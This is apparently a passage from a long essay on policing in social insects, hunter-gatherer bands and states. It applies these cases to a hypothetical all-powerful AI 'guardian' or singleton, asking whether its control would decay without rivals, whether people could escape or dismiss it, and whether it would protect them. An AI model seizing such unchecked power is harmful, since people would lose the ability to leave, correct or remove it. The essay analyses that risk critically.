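A worker always does best by rearing her own son. Her next best option is to rear another worker's son if the queen mated once, or the queen's son if the queen mated more than twice. In the second case, she gains by destroying other workers' eggs as long as the queen's eggs replace them. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so every honeybee worker would benefit from laying eggs herself and from stopping all the others from laying. The biologist Francis Ratnieks published a formal model of this in 1988, before anyone had shown that honeybee workers eat one another's eggs.

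### The honeybee experiments

Ratnieks and Visscher tested the prediction in 1989. They took male eggs laid by workers in queenless colonies and by queens in normal colonies, and used forceps to move both kinds into neighbouring cells of one comb. They placed the comb in another colony, behind a grid that let workers through but not the queen. *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides by Ratnieks, reports that many of the worker-laid eggs were gone within an hour, while the queen-laid eggs remained. Workers discriminated against worker-laid eggs in all 15 colonies. According to Visscher's *Reproductive conflict in honey bees* (1996), fewer than one worker-laid egg in a hundred survived to develop.

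Workers in such experiments also destroyed about half of the queen-laid eggs. Losses that high would make policing very wasteful, but they seem to have been largely due to moving the eggs with forceps. *Killing and Replacing Queen-Laid Eggs* reports much smaller losses among eggs that nobody had moved. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers wrongly removed 9.6 per cent of the queen's eggs from the cells for males. The queen refilled 85 per cent of the emptied cells within three days, so the lasting loss was about 1.4 per cent.

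In a 1996 study, Visscher investigated whether workers in ordinary bee colonies still try to lay. He used differences in an enzyme to identify the mothers of nearly 2,000 male eggs, and estimated that workers laid about 7 per cent of them. This figure is extrapolated from twelve eggs that the queen could not have laid, and the data would fit anything from 4 to 14 per cent. Only about one worker in 10,000 was laying, or three or four in a colony of 35,000. Half of the workers' eggs disappeared in less than half an hour, and only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. The study shows that peace in the colony depends on workers continually removing eggs.

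### Whether policing deters

Policing could work simply by undoing the damage, or it could also reduce the number of workers that try to lay. To separate these effects, Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculated how many workers would lay if nobody removed their eggs. A worker who stops working in order to lay gains because some of the colony's males are now her sons instead of her nephews. She loses because the colony rears fewer young. As more workers lay, each layer's share of the males shrinks, and losing another worker costs the colony more. In a large colony where workers produce most of the males, the two effects balance when the proportion of workers laying is

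(1 − R)/(1 + R)

where R is the relatedness among workers. This gives 14 per cent if the queen mated once, 33 per cent if she mated twice and 54 per cent if she mated ten times. Even among full sisters, then, one worker in seven would lay. In honeybee colonies with a queen, the actual figure is between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent.

When a honeybee colony loses its queen and cannot replace her, policing stops, and the workers rear a last batch of males before the colony dies out. About 40 per cent of the workers lay eggs, reasonably close to the predicted 54 per cent. A queenless colony is an imperfect substitute for a normal colony without policing, because it is dying anyway and its workers lose less by neglecting their work. Still, the difference in worker laying between colonies with and without a queen is very large, and it appears within a single species.

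*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared nine species of wasp and the honeybee. A smaller proportion of workers laid eggs in species where nestmates killed a larger share of worker-laid eggs. In colonies with a queen, fewer workers laid in the species whose workers were less closely related, which is the opposite of what kinship alone would produce. In colonies without a queen, the pattern reversed, and fewer workers laid in the species whose workers were more closely related. Kinship does restrain workers, but policing restrains them more, and it tends to be strictest where kinship is weakest, as Frank's model predicts. Ten species are a small sample, and some other trait that differs among them could contribute to the pattern, though the reversal in queenless colonies makes it less likely that such a trait is the whole explanation.

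*When Resistance Is Useless* calls this restraint "acquiescence", which differs from the deterrence that a police force relies on. Honeybee workers destroy the egg but do not punish the bee that laid it, so no bee needs to learn from experience or fear being caught. Selection has made laying by workers rare over many generations because their eggs seldom survive. People can anticipate a penalty and change their behaviour at once, so deterrence by a guardian could work much faster. Unlike a bee's restraint, it would also depend on their beliefs about the guardian.

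In some ants, nestmates punish the individual worker by attacking her once she has begun to lay eggs, and her ovaries may shrink as a result.

### Monogamy came before policing

These results show what maintains colonies today, but not that policing created them. The evidence on their origin points to kinship, since obligate eusociality arose only where mothers had a single mate. Ågren and colleagues, who stress policing, accept that physically distinct worker castes also seem to have evolved only under that condition.

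By Hamilton's rule, helping evolves more easily when the queen mates only once, because a helper is then as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring. In bees, her relatedness to siblings averages 0.5 if she rears equal numbers of sisters (0.75) and brothers (0.25). If the queen has ten mates, the average falls to 0.275, and a helper would have to rear almost two siblings for each offspring she gave up. Relatedness would not have favored policing in the first colonies, because under monogamy a worker is more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's.

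Queens in several lineages later began to mate with many males. By then, workers in species such as the honeybee had lost the ability to mate, so they could no longer leave and found colonies of their own. Multiple mating made workers less related to one another, which gave them a reason both to compete over producing males and to police one another.

In 1974 the biologist Richard Alexander proposed a different origin, in which parents forced some of their offspring to help. Coercion is common in species with simple societies. In the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, the queen kills up to 70 per cent of the eggs that workers lay. But Ratnieks and Wenseleers point out that some of these societies are tens of millions of years old, and that most of their coercive behaviour makes sense only within a colony, so it presumably evolved later. A mother could have forced daughters to help before colonies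 existed by underfeeding them, but there is little evidence that this happened. In another paper wasp, *Polistes annularis*, the females that found nests in spring vary in size no more than all the females from the nests where they were born. Ratnieks and Wenseleers add that a mother and her helping offspring would all gain from coercing a larva to help, and that the larva would lose nothing if it reared full siblings, so colony life should be more common if coercion had been enough to start it.

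The order of events therefore supports West and colleagues' account of how colonies originate and Ågren and colleagues' account of how large, genetically mixed colonies stay together. This limits the precedent for a guardian, because policing took over in groups that kinship had already formed and whose members could no longer leave. There is no known case in which policing turned solitary, unrelated insects into a colony with a worker caste.

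### What weak control costs

Workers also control which larvae become queens. Honeybee workers build a few large cells and feed royal jelly to the larvae inside. Larvae in ordinary cells get too little food to become queens, so they become workers. Only about 0.01 per cent of females become queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that 56 per cent would if each larva's caste depended only on what was best for its own genes.

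In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, workers lack this control. Queens are no larger than workers, and both grow up in identical closed cells, so the amount of food does not determine a larva's caste. Up to 20 per cent of females develop into queens, although other estimates range from 5 to 14 per cent. The model predicts 20 per cent for a colony whose queen mated once. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year. The surplus queens cannot work or found a colony alone, and the workers soon kill them.

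*Melipona* workers are full sisters, with a relatedness of 0.75, while honeybee workers average about 0.3. Yet honeybees waste far fewer of their young. This is probably the best evidence in insects that effective control can achieve more than close kinship. The timing of control also matters. Killing a surplus queen stops her from challenging the reigning one, but the colony has already fed her and lost the work she would have done as a worker. A guardian that could act only after a harmful project was complete would leave much of the damage in place, even if it acted every time.

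Other stingless bees rear queens in larger cells, which reduces the waste but does not end it. In *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, about 0.6 per cent of the larvae in worker cells develop into miniature queens. These make up 86 per cent of all queens but head only 22 per cent of colonies, so a full-sized queen is about 22 times as likely to head one. Miniature queens persist because a small chance of heading a colony can be worth more to a larva than life as a worker.

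### Other explanations for egg eating

One suggestion is that honeybee workers eat worker-laid eggs because those eggs would not have hatched, rather than because of relatedness. Studies of hatching rates disagree. Two found that worker-laid eggs hatched less often than queen-laid eggs, one found no difference, and one found a slight difference the other way. Ratnieks and Wenseleers consider the suggestion disproved, because honeybees leave dead queen-laid eggs in place and because colonies without a queen rear large numbers of workers' sons.

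A more serious rival to the relatedness explanation is that policing makes colonies more efficient. Workers that compete to reproduce spend time laying and fighting, and together they may produce more male eggs than the colony can rear. Policing could therefore benefit every worker, however many males the queen mated with. In *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, Hammond and Keller (2004) compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, correcting for shared ancestry, and found that workers did not produce more of the males in species where relatedness favoured it. In 30 of the 43 species in which workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, workers produced fewer than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller also suspected that most known cases of policing came from species with multiple mating because researchers had looked there first.

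Wenseleers and Ratnieks then compared 109 species and reached a different result. Among species with observations of behaviour, they found worker policing in all seven in which workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of the 34 others. Workers' sons made up 0.14 per cent of males in the first kind of species and 14 per cent in the second. The larger sample makes it likely that relatedness has an effect. However, 14 per cent is still low for species in which relatedness favours workers' sons, so efficiency or policing by the queen seems to be needed to explain it.

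The Cape honeybee of South Africa allows a cleaner test. Its workers can lay female eggs without mating, and the daughters are their clones. A worker is therefore as closely related to a sister's daughter as to the sister herself. Because the queen's daughters are also her sisters, she gains nothing in relatedness by replacing worker-laid eggs with the queen's. Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks, in *Cape honeybees, Apis mellifera capensis, police worker-laid eggs*, found that the workers police anyway. This supports the explanation that policing makes the colony more efficient, although the bees could also have inherited the habit from ancestors whose workers laid only male eggs.

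Some workers police to make room for their own eggs. In several species the workers that destroy eggs also lay them. In the bumblebee *Bombus wilmattae*, about 85 per cent of the males are workers' sons, and as many as eight workers in a colony reproduce. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* suggests that these few workers may eat the eggs of their rivals and even of the queen, though nobody has observed it. This would reduce competition without serving the colony, and an egg count alone could not distinguish it from honeybee policing.

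Newer experiments suggest that egg eating has more than one function. For *Policing is more effective against eggs of non-natal versus natal* (2023), researchers introduced eggs into bumblebee colonies. Early in the season, 15 per cent of the eggs laid by workers from other colonies remained after 20 hours, against 24 per cent of those laid by the colony's own workers. At that stage a colony's own workers do not normally lay, so worker-laid eggs usually come from intruders. In the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, workers almost never lay while they have a queen, and even without one they take about 60 days to start. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* therefore proposes that its workers may destroy any egg that smells unfamiliar. If so, egg eating in that ant is closer to defence against foreign brood than to policing.

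### Who does the policing

In species with small colonies, such as many bumblebees and paper wasps, the queen does much of the policing by attacking workers or eating their eggs. Ratnieks argues that this cannot work in a honeybee colony of up to 50,000, because one queen cannot watch so many workers. Workers can police a colony that large because the number of potential enforcers grows with the colony. Hammond and Keller found that the proportion of males that were workers' sons did not change with colony size, so they give size less weight. A guardian with enough sensors might not have the queen's limits, but insects offer no example of a single enforcer that controls a very large colony.

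When a colony depends on one enforcer, the other members have a reason to remove it. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen, their mother, and then lay eggs without her interference. Honeybee workers would gain little by killing any one policing worker, because thousands of others would still eat their eggs.

The honeybee queen probably makes this policing possible, though she does not command it. Workers need a reliable way to tell her eggs from those of other workers. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (Oi, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the common wasp, the queen's chemical signals discourage workers from laying and also mark her eggs. The same hormone that makes her fertile controls those signals, which may help make them a reliable sign of her fertility. Despite much searching, researchers had no conclusive evidence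 of what the honeybee queen's mark was when *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals* appeared in 2009. The nearest thing to a command is in the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*. When a nestmate challenges the breeding female, a chemical signal causes workers to seize the challenger and hold her down by the limbs.

Policing in honeybees is stable even though each worker would gain by laying eggs. She cannot exempt herself, because the other workers can reach her eggs as easily as she can reach theirs. Policing also takes a worker almost no effort, so it matters little that the whole colony shares the benefit. A guardian, by contrast, could break its own rules unless someone else was able to stop it, and the policing would not be shared among thousands of equals.

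What policing protects depends on the interests of those who do it. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that coercion in insect colonies typically increases inequality among relatives, because it reserves reproduction for a few. The University of Sussex describes worker insects as "to some degree oppressed" but not as slaves, since they gain by rearing their brothers and sisters. Among unrelated people, punishment more often promotes fairness. In a comparison of 15 small-scale societies that Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite, people cooperated more where they punished uncooperative members more. Stricter policing goes with more cooperation in both insects and people, but this does not show that the result is good for those who cooperate.

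## Do states belong in the series?

A state polices millions of mostly unrelated people, so it resembles a guardian more closely than a beehive does. But states are only about five thousand years old, and people lived in small groups without them for far longer. Those groups also policed their members, so comparing them with states helps show what a central authority adds.

### Policing without a ruler

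Nomadic hunter-gatherers live in bands, often of 30 to 50 people, whose leaders can advise but cannot give orders. When the anthropologist Richard Lee asked about headmen among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, a man told him that "each of us is headman over himself". Another anthropologist, Christopher Boehm, searched the published descriptions of such societies for cases of people punishing someone who tried to dominate them. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), he argues that bands stay equal because their members deliberately combine against anyone who becomes bossy, so that followers dominate their leaders.

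The mildest penalty is gossip, which everyone knows is going on. Criticism and ridicule come next. When a man among the Hadza of Tanzania tried to persuade others to work for him, they let him see that they found his efforts funny. The Arapaho of North America let one unpopular chief keep his title but ignored his orders. Bands may also avoid an offender. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with an Inuit group called the Utku, lost her temper with visiting sportsmen who had ruined one of the group's two canoes and wanted to borrow the other. Her hosts, who regard anger as dangerous, stayed away from her tent for months. They relented after learning that she had been angry on their behalf.

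If all this fails, a band can move away from a bully or kill him. Killing is risky because his relatives may take revenge, so the group often asks one of his own kinsmen to do it. The Iliaura of Australia got rid of a quarrelsome man by handing him over to a vengeance party from another group. Boehm found reports of executions for overaggressive behaviour in Africa, Australia and North America, including the Arctic. He looked for informative cases rather than a representative sample, so his survey can't show how often bands succeed. They sometimes fail, as in Greenland, where a powerful shaman killed repeatedly and his neighbours responded only by treating him with great respect.

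Bands are much worse at stopping sudden violence. Nobody has the authority to end a fight, and people have been killed trying to break one up. A man who kills over adultery, for example, usually joins another band, and his old band does not usually punish him. Lee recorded 22 killings over about fifty years in a !Kung population of roughly 1,500, which is about 29 per 100,000 people a year, several times the recent rate in the United States.

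### What a ruler gains by keeping order

Hierarchy returned after people began to farm and live in larger groups. The German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the organisation that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in a territory. Taxes pay for soldiers and officials, so no individual has to bear the burden of confronting an offender. Courts punish a killer on everyone's behalf, which gives the victim's relatives less reason to take revenge.

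These arrangements benefit nearly everybody, but that doesn't explain how they arise. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the American economist Olson (1993) first explains why large groups rarely agree to create them. Suppose a patrol costs the family that organises it 10 units and is worth 1,000 to the whole group. In a band of ten families, the organisers receive 100 units, far more than they spent. In a society of 100,000 families, they receive a hundredth of a unit, so they leave the job to someone else. Olson knew of no large society that had obtained peace through an agreement among its members.

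Olson's alternative came from reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but also used his army against roving bandits, and most of his subjects seem to have preferred him to the bandits. Olson thought they had good reason. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit, so people stop producing things worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take part of what people produce every year. He then gains by leaving them enough to make work worthwhile, and by forbidding others to rob or murder them, since every victim is a taxpayer. He also gains from public works that raise his tax revenue by more than they cost.

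Suppose that a country would produce 100 units a year without taxes, and that each percentage point of tax reduces output by one unit.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler collects | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |

A ruler who cares only about revenue raises taxes to 50 per cent and no higher. His subjects keep a quarter of what they could have produced, which is still an improvement if bandits would have left them less. He protects them and takes as much as he can out of the same self-interest. Olson compares him to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle, and thinks this is more accurate than calling such a state a predator.

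Olson calls the ruler's stake in the whole economy an "encompassing interest". An elected majority has a larger stake, because its members also earn their living in the country. If they earned a third of all market income in the example above, they would do best with a tax of 25 per cent. A lobby whose members earn 1 per cent of national income has so small a stake that it gains from any transfer to itself until the cost to the country reaches a hundred times what it receives. The stake works much as relatedness does in Steven Frank's model of competing herders, since in both people restrain themselves to the extent that the damage falls on them.

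A ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a mill worth 100 units earns 10 a year, and the ruler takes a third of that in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to reign for forty years collects more by taxing the mill than by seizing it, while one who expects to fall within ten years gains more by seizing it. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and why hereditary succession was useful even though a king's son was rarely the most able candidate. An absolute ruler also cannot make a fully credible promise to respect property, because by definition no court can overrule him.

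An ageless AI guardian would have no heirs to worry about, so it might not have the short horizon of an insecure king, but its promises would be no easier to enforce. It might also lack the motive in Olson's argument, in which the warlord protects his subjects because he lives on their work. A guardian whose machines produced everything it needed would lose nothing if people became poorer.

The economist Tyler Cowen's *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) questions whether real dictators fit the theory, since Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximising businessmen. Mao was secure in power when his policies helped to cause the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people. Olson grants that autocrats spend heavily on armies and prestige, but the ruler in his theory still wants the economy to grow so that he can pay for them. A ruler who puts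 ideology above revenue lacks that reason to abandon policies that damage the economy. Olson's theory therefore explains why a ruler would suppress other people's theft better than it predicts how he will treat his subjects.

Olson expects more reliable limits to arise when no leader can defeat the others. But each may still set up a small autocracy of his own unless their followers live intermingled in one territory. He thinks England met these conditions after its civil wars. No faction was strong enough to impose its will, so in 1689 the leaders settled for a Parliament that included them all, with independent judges and a Bill of Rights to protect them from one another. This somewhat supports the position that many enforcers are better than one, although the English leaders needed a common state within which to check each other.

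### Whether states reduce violence

The psychologist Steven Pinker gathered the best-known figures in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). At 21 prehistoric sites, an average of about 15 per cent of the dead had died in warfare. He estimates that the share for the whole world in the twentieth century was about 3 per cent, including genocides and man-made famines. War killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 a year in a sample of stateless societies, and about 60 per 100,000 a year worldwide in the twentieth century.

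Other scholars have reached similar figures. The economist Samuel Bowles estimated in 2009 that war caused about 14 per cent of deaths in a set of hunter-gatherer societies. The military historian Azar Gat put the figure at about 15 per cent of adults and 25 per cent of men in simple societies. All three scholars drew on many of the same excavations and field studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

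Critics object first to the samples. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued that Pinker's list of sites favoured unusually violent places and included some with only a single violent death. Archaeologists are more likely to publish a massacre than an uneventful cemetery, though they also miss some violent deaths because many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. Field studies are biased too, because anthropologists often arrived after colonists had brought guns, disease and new rivalries. These could make a society more violent than before, while colonial police could make it less violent.

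The category "stateless" also combines nomadic bands with farming villages that raid one another, and most of the very high figures come from the farmers. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal events in 21 nomadic band societies. Lone individuals committed more than half, and most arose from personal quarrels, accidents or executions within the group, which few people would call war. This distinction matters less for the comparison with a guardian than for the history of war, because a guardian would be expected to prevent personal killings as well.

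Comparing percentages can also mislead when one population is tiny. A single killing in a band of 100 people gives a rate of 1,000 per 100,000 for that year, while a large country can fight a major war without sending 1 percent of its people to the front. Some anthropologists therefore think the share of a population that dies in war falls as the population grows, whatever the form of government. But a lower share still means a lower risk of violent death for each person, and policing is supposed to reduce that risk.

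The more serious difficulty is that states kill a great many people themselves, even though they prevent some killing. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of everyone alive, and Pinker's low average for the century depends on spreading such deaths over many quieter years. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb have argued that the largest wars are so rare and destructive that we can learn little about the underlying risk from a few peaceful decades. States have also killed enormous numbers of their own citizens, as in Stalin's purges.

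Homicide among citizens is a cleaner test of policing. Historians estimate more than 20 homicides per 100,000 people a year in late medieval England, and the rate today is about one. Better medicine accounts for some of the fall. The medieval rate is not far below Lee's figure for the !Kung, although England already had a king, courts and taxes. So having a state isn't enough to bring peace, and its courts may need centuries to become trusted and effective.

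The form of government seems to matter as well. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World*, a comparison of societies described by anthropologists, found less war within a society or language group where political systems were more participatory. The finding is not limited to modern democracies, since half of the societies had no political unit larger than a band or village when outsiders first described them. Participation may produce peace, or peace may make participation easier, but the correlation does not support the idea that order depends on concentrating power.

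### War and the making of states

If competition between societies built states, then states have something in common with bodies and colonies, which selection between wholes helped to shape. The American anthropologist Robert Carneiro gave the simplest account in 1970. In his account, Amazonian villages fought often without forming states because a defeated village could move to another part of the forest. In the coastal valleys of Peru, desert, mountains and sea surrounded the good farmland. Once the valleys had filled up, the losers had nowhere to go, so they stayed and paid tribute, and the winners came to rule whole valleys, and eventually several at once. Carneiro called this condition "circumscription". Members of a band usually deal with a domineering leader by leaving him, but circumscribed people cannot leave without losing their farmland.

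The sociologist Charles Tilly made a similar argument for Europe. Rulers at war needed money and officials to collect it, and those who raised more could conquer those who raised less. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. That is severe selection, but it differs from selection among bee colonies because a colony's workers die with it, while most people in a fallen kingdom lived on under the victor, with their families and often their language and customs. Competition between states can therefore spread a type of government without making citizens any more willing to sacrifice themselves for it.

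Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to studying history, and his colleagues tested the role of war with a computer model published in 2013. They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres across, and each farming square began as a small independent community. Communities could acquire institutions that help large societies hold together but take resources to maintain, and that tend to disappear unless something favours them. Communities fought, and a victor could annex the loser and impose its own institutions. The modellers let horse-based military technology spread outward from the Eurasian steppe, which made war more intense wherever it arrived. The model's predictions of where large states would appear between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in the historical record.

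That is a good fit for such a simple model, but it cannot rule out other causes that followed the same geography, such as trade. Turchin and others therefore built Seshat, a databank in which researchers and historians code the features of past societies. In a 2018 analysis of 414 societies from 30 regions, features such as population, territory, levels of administration and writing rose together so closely that a single scale captured about three-quarters of the variation. A 2022 analysis compared 17 possible causes of growing complexity. Farming and military technology, especially cavalry and iron weapons, had the best support.

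The databank has had one serious failure. A 2019 paper in *Nature* used it to argue that gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues found that the analysis had treated missing information as evidence that a society had no such gods, in about 60 per cent of the entries on the question. The paper was retracted in 2021. The error concerned religion and does not refute the later result on war. But early societies without writing have the most gaps in any such databank, and they matter most for deciding what came first.

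If war did build states, their success at keeping order at home is weaker evidence for a guardian than it appears. Wars may have eliminated the disorderly states, much as selection eliminated badly policed colonies. Whether order can last without such elimination is a separate question.

### Whether humans have made a transition

Philosophers and social scientists compared societies with organisms long before biologists had a theory of transitions. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* lists Plato, Thomas Hobbes, Herbert Spencer and Émile Durkheim among those who did. The current disagreement is mostly about which features of an organism a society would need.

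West and colleagues exclude humans from the major transitions, while Maynard Smith and Szathmáry include human societies with language. The two positions are compatible because they use different criteria. Neither makes the state a transition, since language is far older than the state.

Several biologists take positions in between. In 2007 Stephen Stearns asked in a paper's title whether humans are "stalled part way" through a transition from individual to group. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argued in 2021 that culture now adapts people to their surroundings faster than genes do and weakens genetic adaptation. Because culture belongs largely to groups, they argued, this moves adaptation towards the group. *Evolution and sustainability* describes the process as a partial or ongoing transition in both inheritance and individuality. The claim that a transition is ongoing is hard to test,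 because a society that stayed permanently at its present level would look the same for a long time.

Other proposals differ on when the change happened. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection of papers on the subject. One places the change more than half a million years ago, when bands joined into tribes with distinct cultures. Another finds evidence for it in the shift between two early traditions of stone tools. Two date it to the origin of farming, and Rainey's considers a possible future union of humans and AI. Dates this far apart suggest that the criteria are loose enough to fit almost any large change in human life. Carmel and colleagues call the field "still largely speculative", and the collection ends with a paper by Daniel McShea, who argues that no such transition has happened or is under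 way.

The dates also bear on whether the state is the relevant step. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, trace a long build-up of cooperation that ended in egalitarian societies with suppressed competition. On that view, Boehm's bands came closest to the earlier transitions, and states appeared long afterwards. The economist Lisi Krall, in *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, places the break at the start of grain farming, which she compares with the fungus farming of ants and termites. She thinks grain farming fundamentally changed the individual's relation to the group. City dwellers who cannot grow food depend on a larger system, but most could live and raise children in another city or country, so they don't depend on one particular society the way a liver cell depends on one particular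 body.

An experiment by one of the sceptics raises a different doubt about suppressing conflict among people. In a standard public goods game, four players might each receive 20 units of money and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. Each unit contributed returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Real players usually contribute a fair amount, and many researchers have taken this as a sign of concern for others. However, a selfish player can only err by contributing, so any mistake looks like generosity.

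In *Resistance to extreme strategies, rather than prosocial preferences, can explain human cooperation* (2010), Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues changed the payoffs so that each player earned the most by contributing everything, which meant selfish and generous players should have made the same choice. Contributions rose, but not to the maximum, and players still saw the other members of their group as competitors. Kümmerli and colleagues concluded that people make imperfect decisions and tend to avoid extremes, so the exact amount they contribute is poor evidence of their motives.

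A later experiment supports the same conclusion. Contributions in these games usually decline over repeated rounds, and one explanation is that generous players retaliate against selfish ones. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated what players learned about others' decisions from what they learned about their own earnings. Among 616 participants in Switzerland, learning how to earn more explained the decline better than retaliation did.

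In Frank's model, individuals cooperate fully once competition no longer benefits them. People in these games did not cooperate fully, even though nobody had any reason to hold back. The stakes were small and the players had little time to learn, so the shortfall in cooperation would probably be smaller in a society whose rules had been stable for generations. Still, a guardian that made cooperation in everyone's interest should expect some people to misunderstand or distrust the rules. It would then have to decide whether to punish harmful acts that brought the offender no gain.

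### Strangers who can leave, rebel and reproduce

States are the only large-scale example of policing among unrelated people, and they are good evidence that it can work. They differ from bodies and colonies in what their members can still do.

People can sometimes leave a state. More than two and a half million people had left East Germany for the West before its government closed the border in Berlin in 1961 and built a wall to stop losing workers. Such departures restrain a ruler much as desertion restrains the leader of a band. They also let cheaters escape, as when a killer joins another band. Under a guardian with authority over the whole planet, people would have nowhere else to go, so it could catch offenders whom states cannot reach, but it would have less need to treat anyone well.

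Rebellion is possible, but Olson argues that the individual rebel bears the danger while everyone gets the benefits, so subjects may tolerate a ruler whom nearly all of them would like to remove. He notes that autocrats have survived while inflicting great suffering, and that when they do fall, it is often because of a disputed succession, and another autocrat often replaces them. A state's survival is therefore little evidence that its people are better off than they would be under different rules. A guardian without successors would also remove succession, the moment when autocracies are most likely to change.

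States have never reserved reproduction for a few members as honeybees do. Even China, which limited most couples to one child from about 1980 to 2015, created no breeding caste. Each generation therefore brings new people with their own families and ambitions, and states still need police. This makes the state a poor example of a transition, but probably a better model for a guardian than a body is, because strangers in a state can live with little violence while keeping their own interests. In the countries where that has worked best, however, citizens can also dismiss the people in charge.

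## Can suppression last when the whole has no rivals?

States that lost control of their territory usually lost it to someone else, and bodies that police their cells badly die while others leave descendants. But nothing would replace a guardian that failed. Bostrom counts the lack of rivals as a singleton's main merit, because no competitor can punish it for spending resources on leisure, art or anything else that gives no competitive advantage. The lack of rivals also means that no competitor can punish it for letting its policing decay.

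### One group on its own

In the two-group example, cooperators gained ground only because the mostly cooperative group A grew while group B shrank. Now suppose A is alone. Its cooperators have 1.8 offspring for every 2.0 that its cheaters have, so the ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls by a tenth in one generation. If it keeps falling at that rate, cooperators drop from 80 per cent of the group to about 58 per cent after ten generations and 33 per cent after twenty.

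The full calculation gives a worse result, because a cheater's lead in the example stays at 0.2 offspring, which becomes a larger relative advantage as the group gets poorer and everyone has fewer offspring.

| Generation | Cooperators, if the ratio always falls by a tenth | Cooperators, if the lead stays at 0.2 offspring | Cooperators, if policing removes a tenth of cheaters' offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
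| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 58% | 55% | 80% |
| 20 | 33% | 14% | 80% |

The group grows at first. Once cooperators make up less than a third of it, members average fewer than one offspring each and the group starts to shrink. A group made up only of cheaters averages 0.4 offspring per member and soon dies out.

Policing that removes a tenth of the cheaters' offspring brings them down to 1.8 each, the same as the cooperators, and the loss stops. But if an accident cuts the cooperators to 70 per cent, each cooperator has 1.6 offspring and each policed cheater has 1.62, so cheating spreads again unless policing becomes stricter.

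Some cooperators also have to do the policing. Suppose half of them do, and have 2 per cent fewer offspring as a result. The other cooperators get the same protection without this loss, so the ratio of police to other cooperators halves about every 34 generations. Eventually too few police remain to hold the cheaters back.

Brandvain and Wade, in *The evolution of competition and policing*, found the same opposition between levels in Steven Frank's model of policing. They worked out separately how selection acts within families of siblings and among those families. If everyone is equally competitive, Frank's formula for an individual's fitness reduces to

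w = (1 − ca) × [1 − z(1 − A)]

where a is the individual's policing effort, A is the family's average effort, c is the cost of policing and z is the level of competitiveness. The second bracket is the family's output, which is the same for all its members. Only the first bracket distinguishes one member from another, and it is smaller for those who police more. Selection within families therefore always reduced costly policing, and it had no effect on policing that cost nothing. Policing spread only because families with more of it left more offspring than other families did.

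Selection among families favoured policing about twice as strongly in families of full siblings as in families of half-siblings, because families of full siblings differ more from one another. Brandvain and Wade conclude that policing evolves by the same process as kin selection and is not an alternative to it. In the long run, their model still predicts, as Frank's does, that strict policing goes with low relatedness.

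In Frank's model, a lone policer among four strangers did worse than the others in its group, and policing spread only because members of other groups did even worse. If there were only one group, the policer would still be worse off than the others, and policing would not spread.

These models assume that police inherit their behaviour and have fewer offspring because of it. A guardian could instead tax everyone to pay inspectors, so that inspectors lost nothing by policing. This removes the steady pressure against policing but adds no pressure in favour of it, so if inspections lapsed, nothing in the model would bring them back.

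### Groups that live, die and are replaced

Paul Rainey and his colleagues have tested what selection among wholes can do, using glass vials of broth in place of the reeds in his imaginary pond. As in the pond, the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* runs short of oxygen except at the surface, where mutants called wrinkly spreaders make extra glue and form a mat. Some of their descendants, called smooth cells, cheat by benefiting from the mat without making glue. When these cheaters become numerous, the mat collapses.

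Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, made these cheaters part of how mats reproduced. Each line began with a single wrinkly type, and its mat had to stay intact for six days and produce some smooth cells. The researchers moved the smooth cells to a fresh vial, where they had three days to produce wrinkly cells again. One colony of the most common wrinkly type then founded the next generation. A line that missed any step counted as extinct. In a trial of 120 lines, with extinct lines not replaced, every line went extinct by the sixth generation, usually because its mat had not produced enough smooth cells in time.

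In the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. This happened about five times per generation in each population. The experiment ran for ten generations over 140 days and used 2,400 vials. Every population still had living lines at the end.

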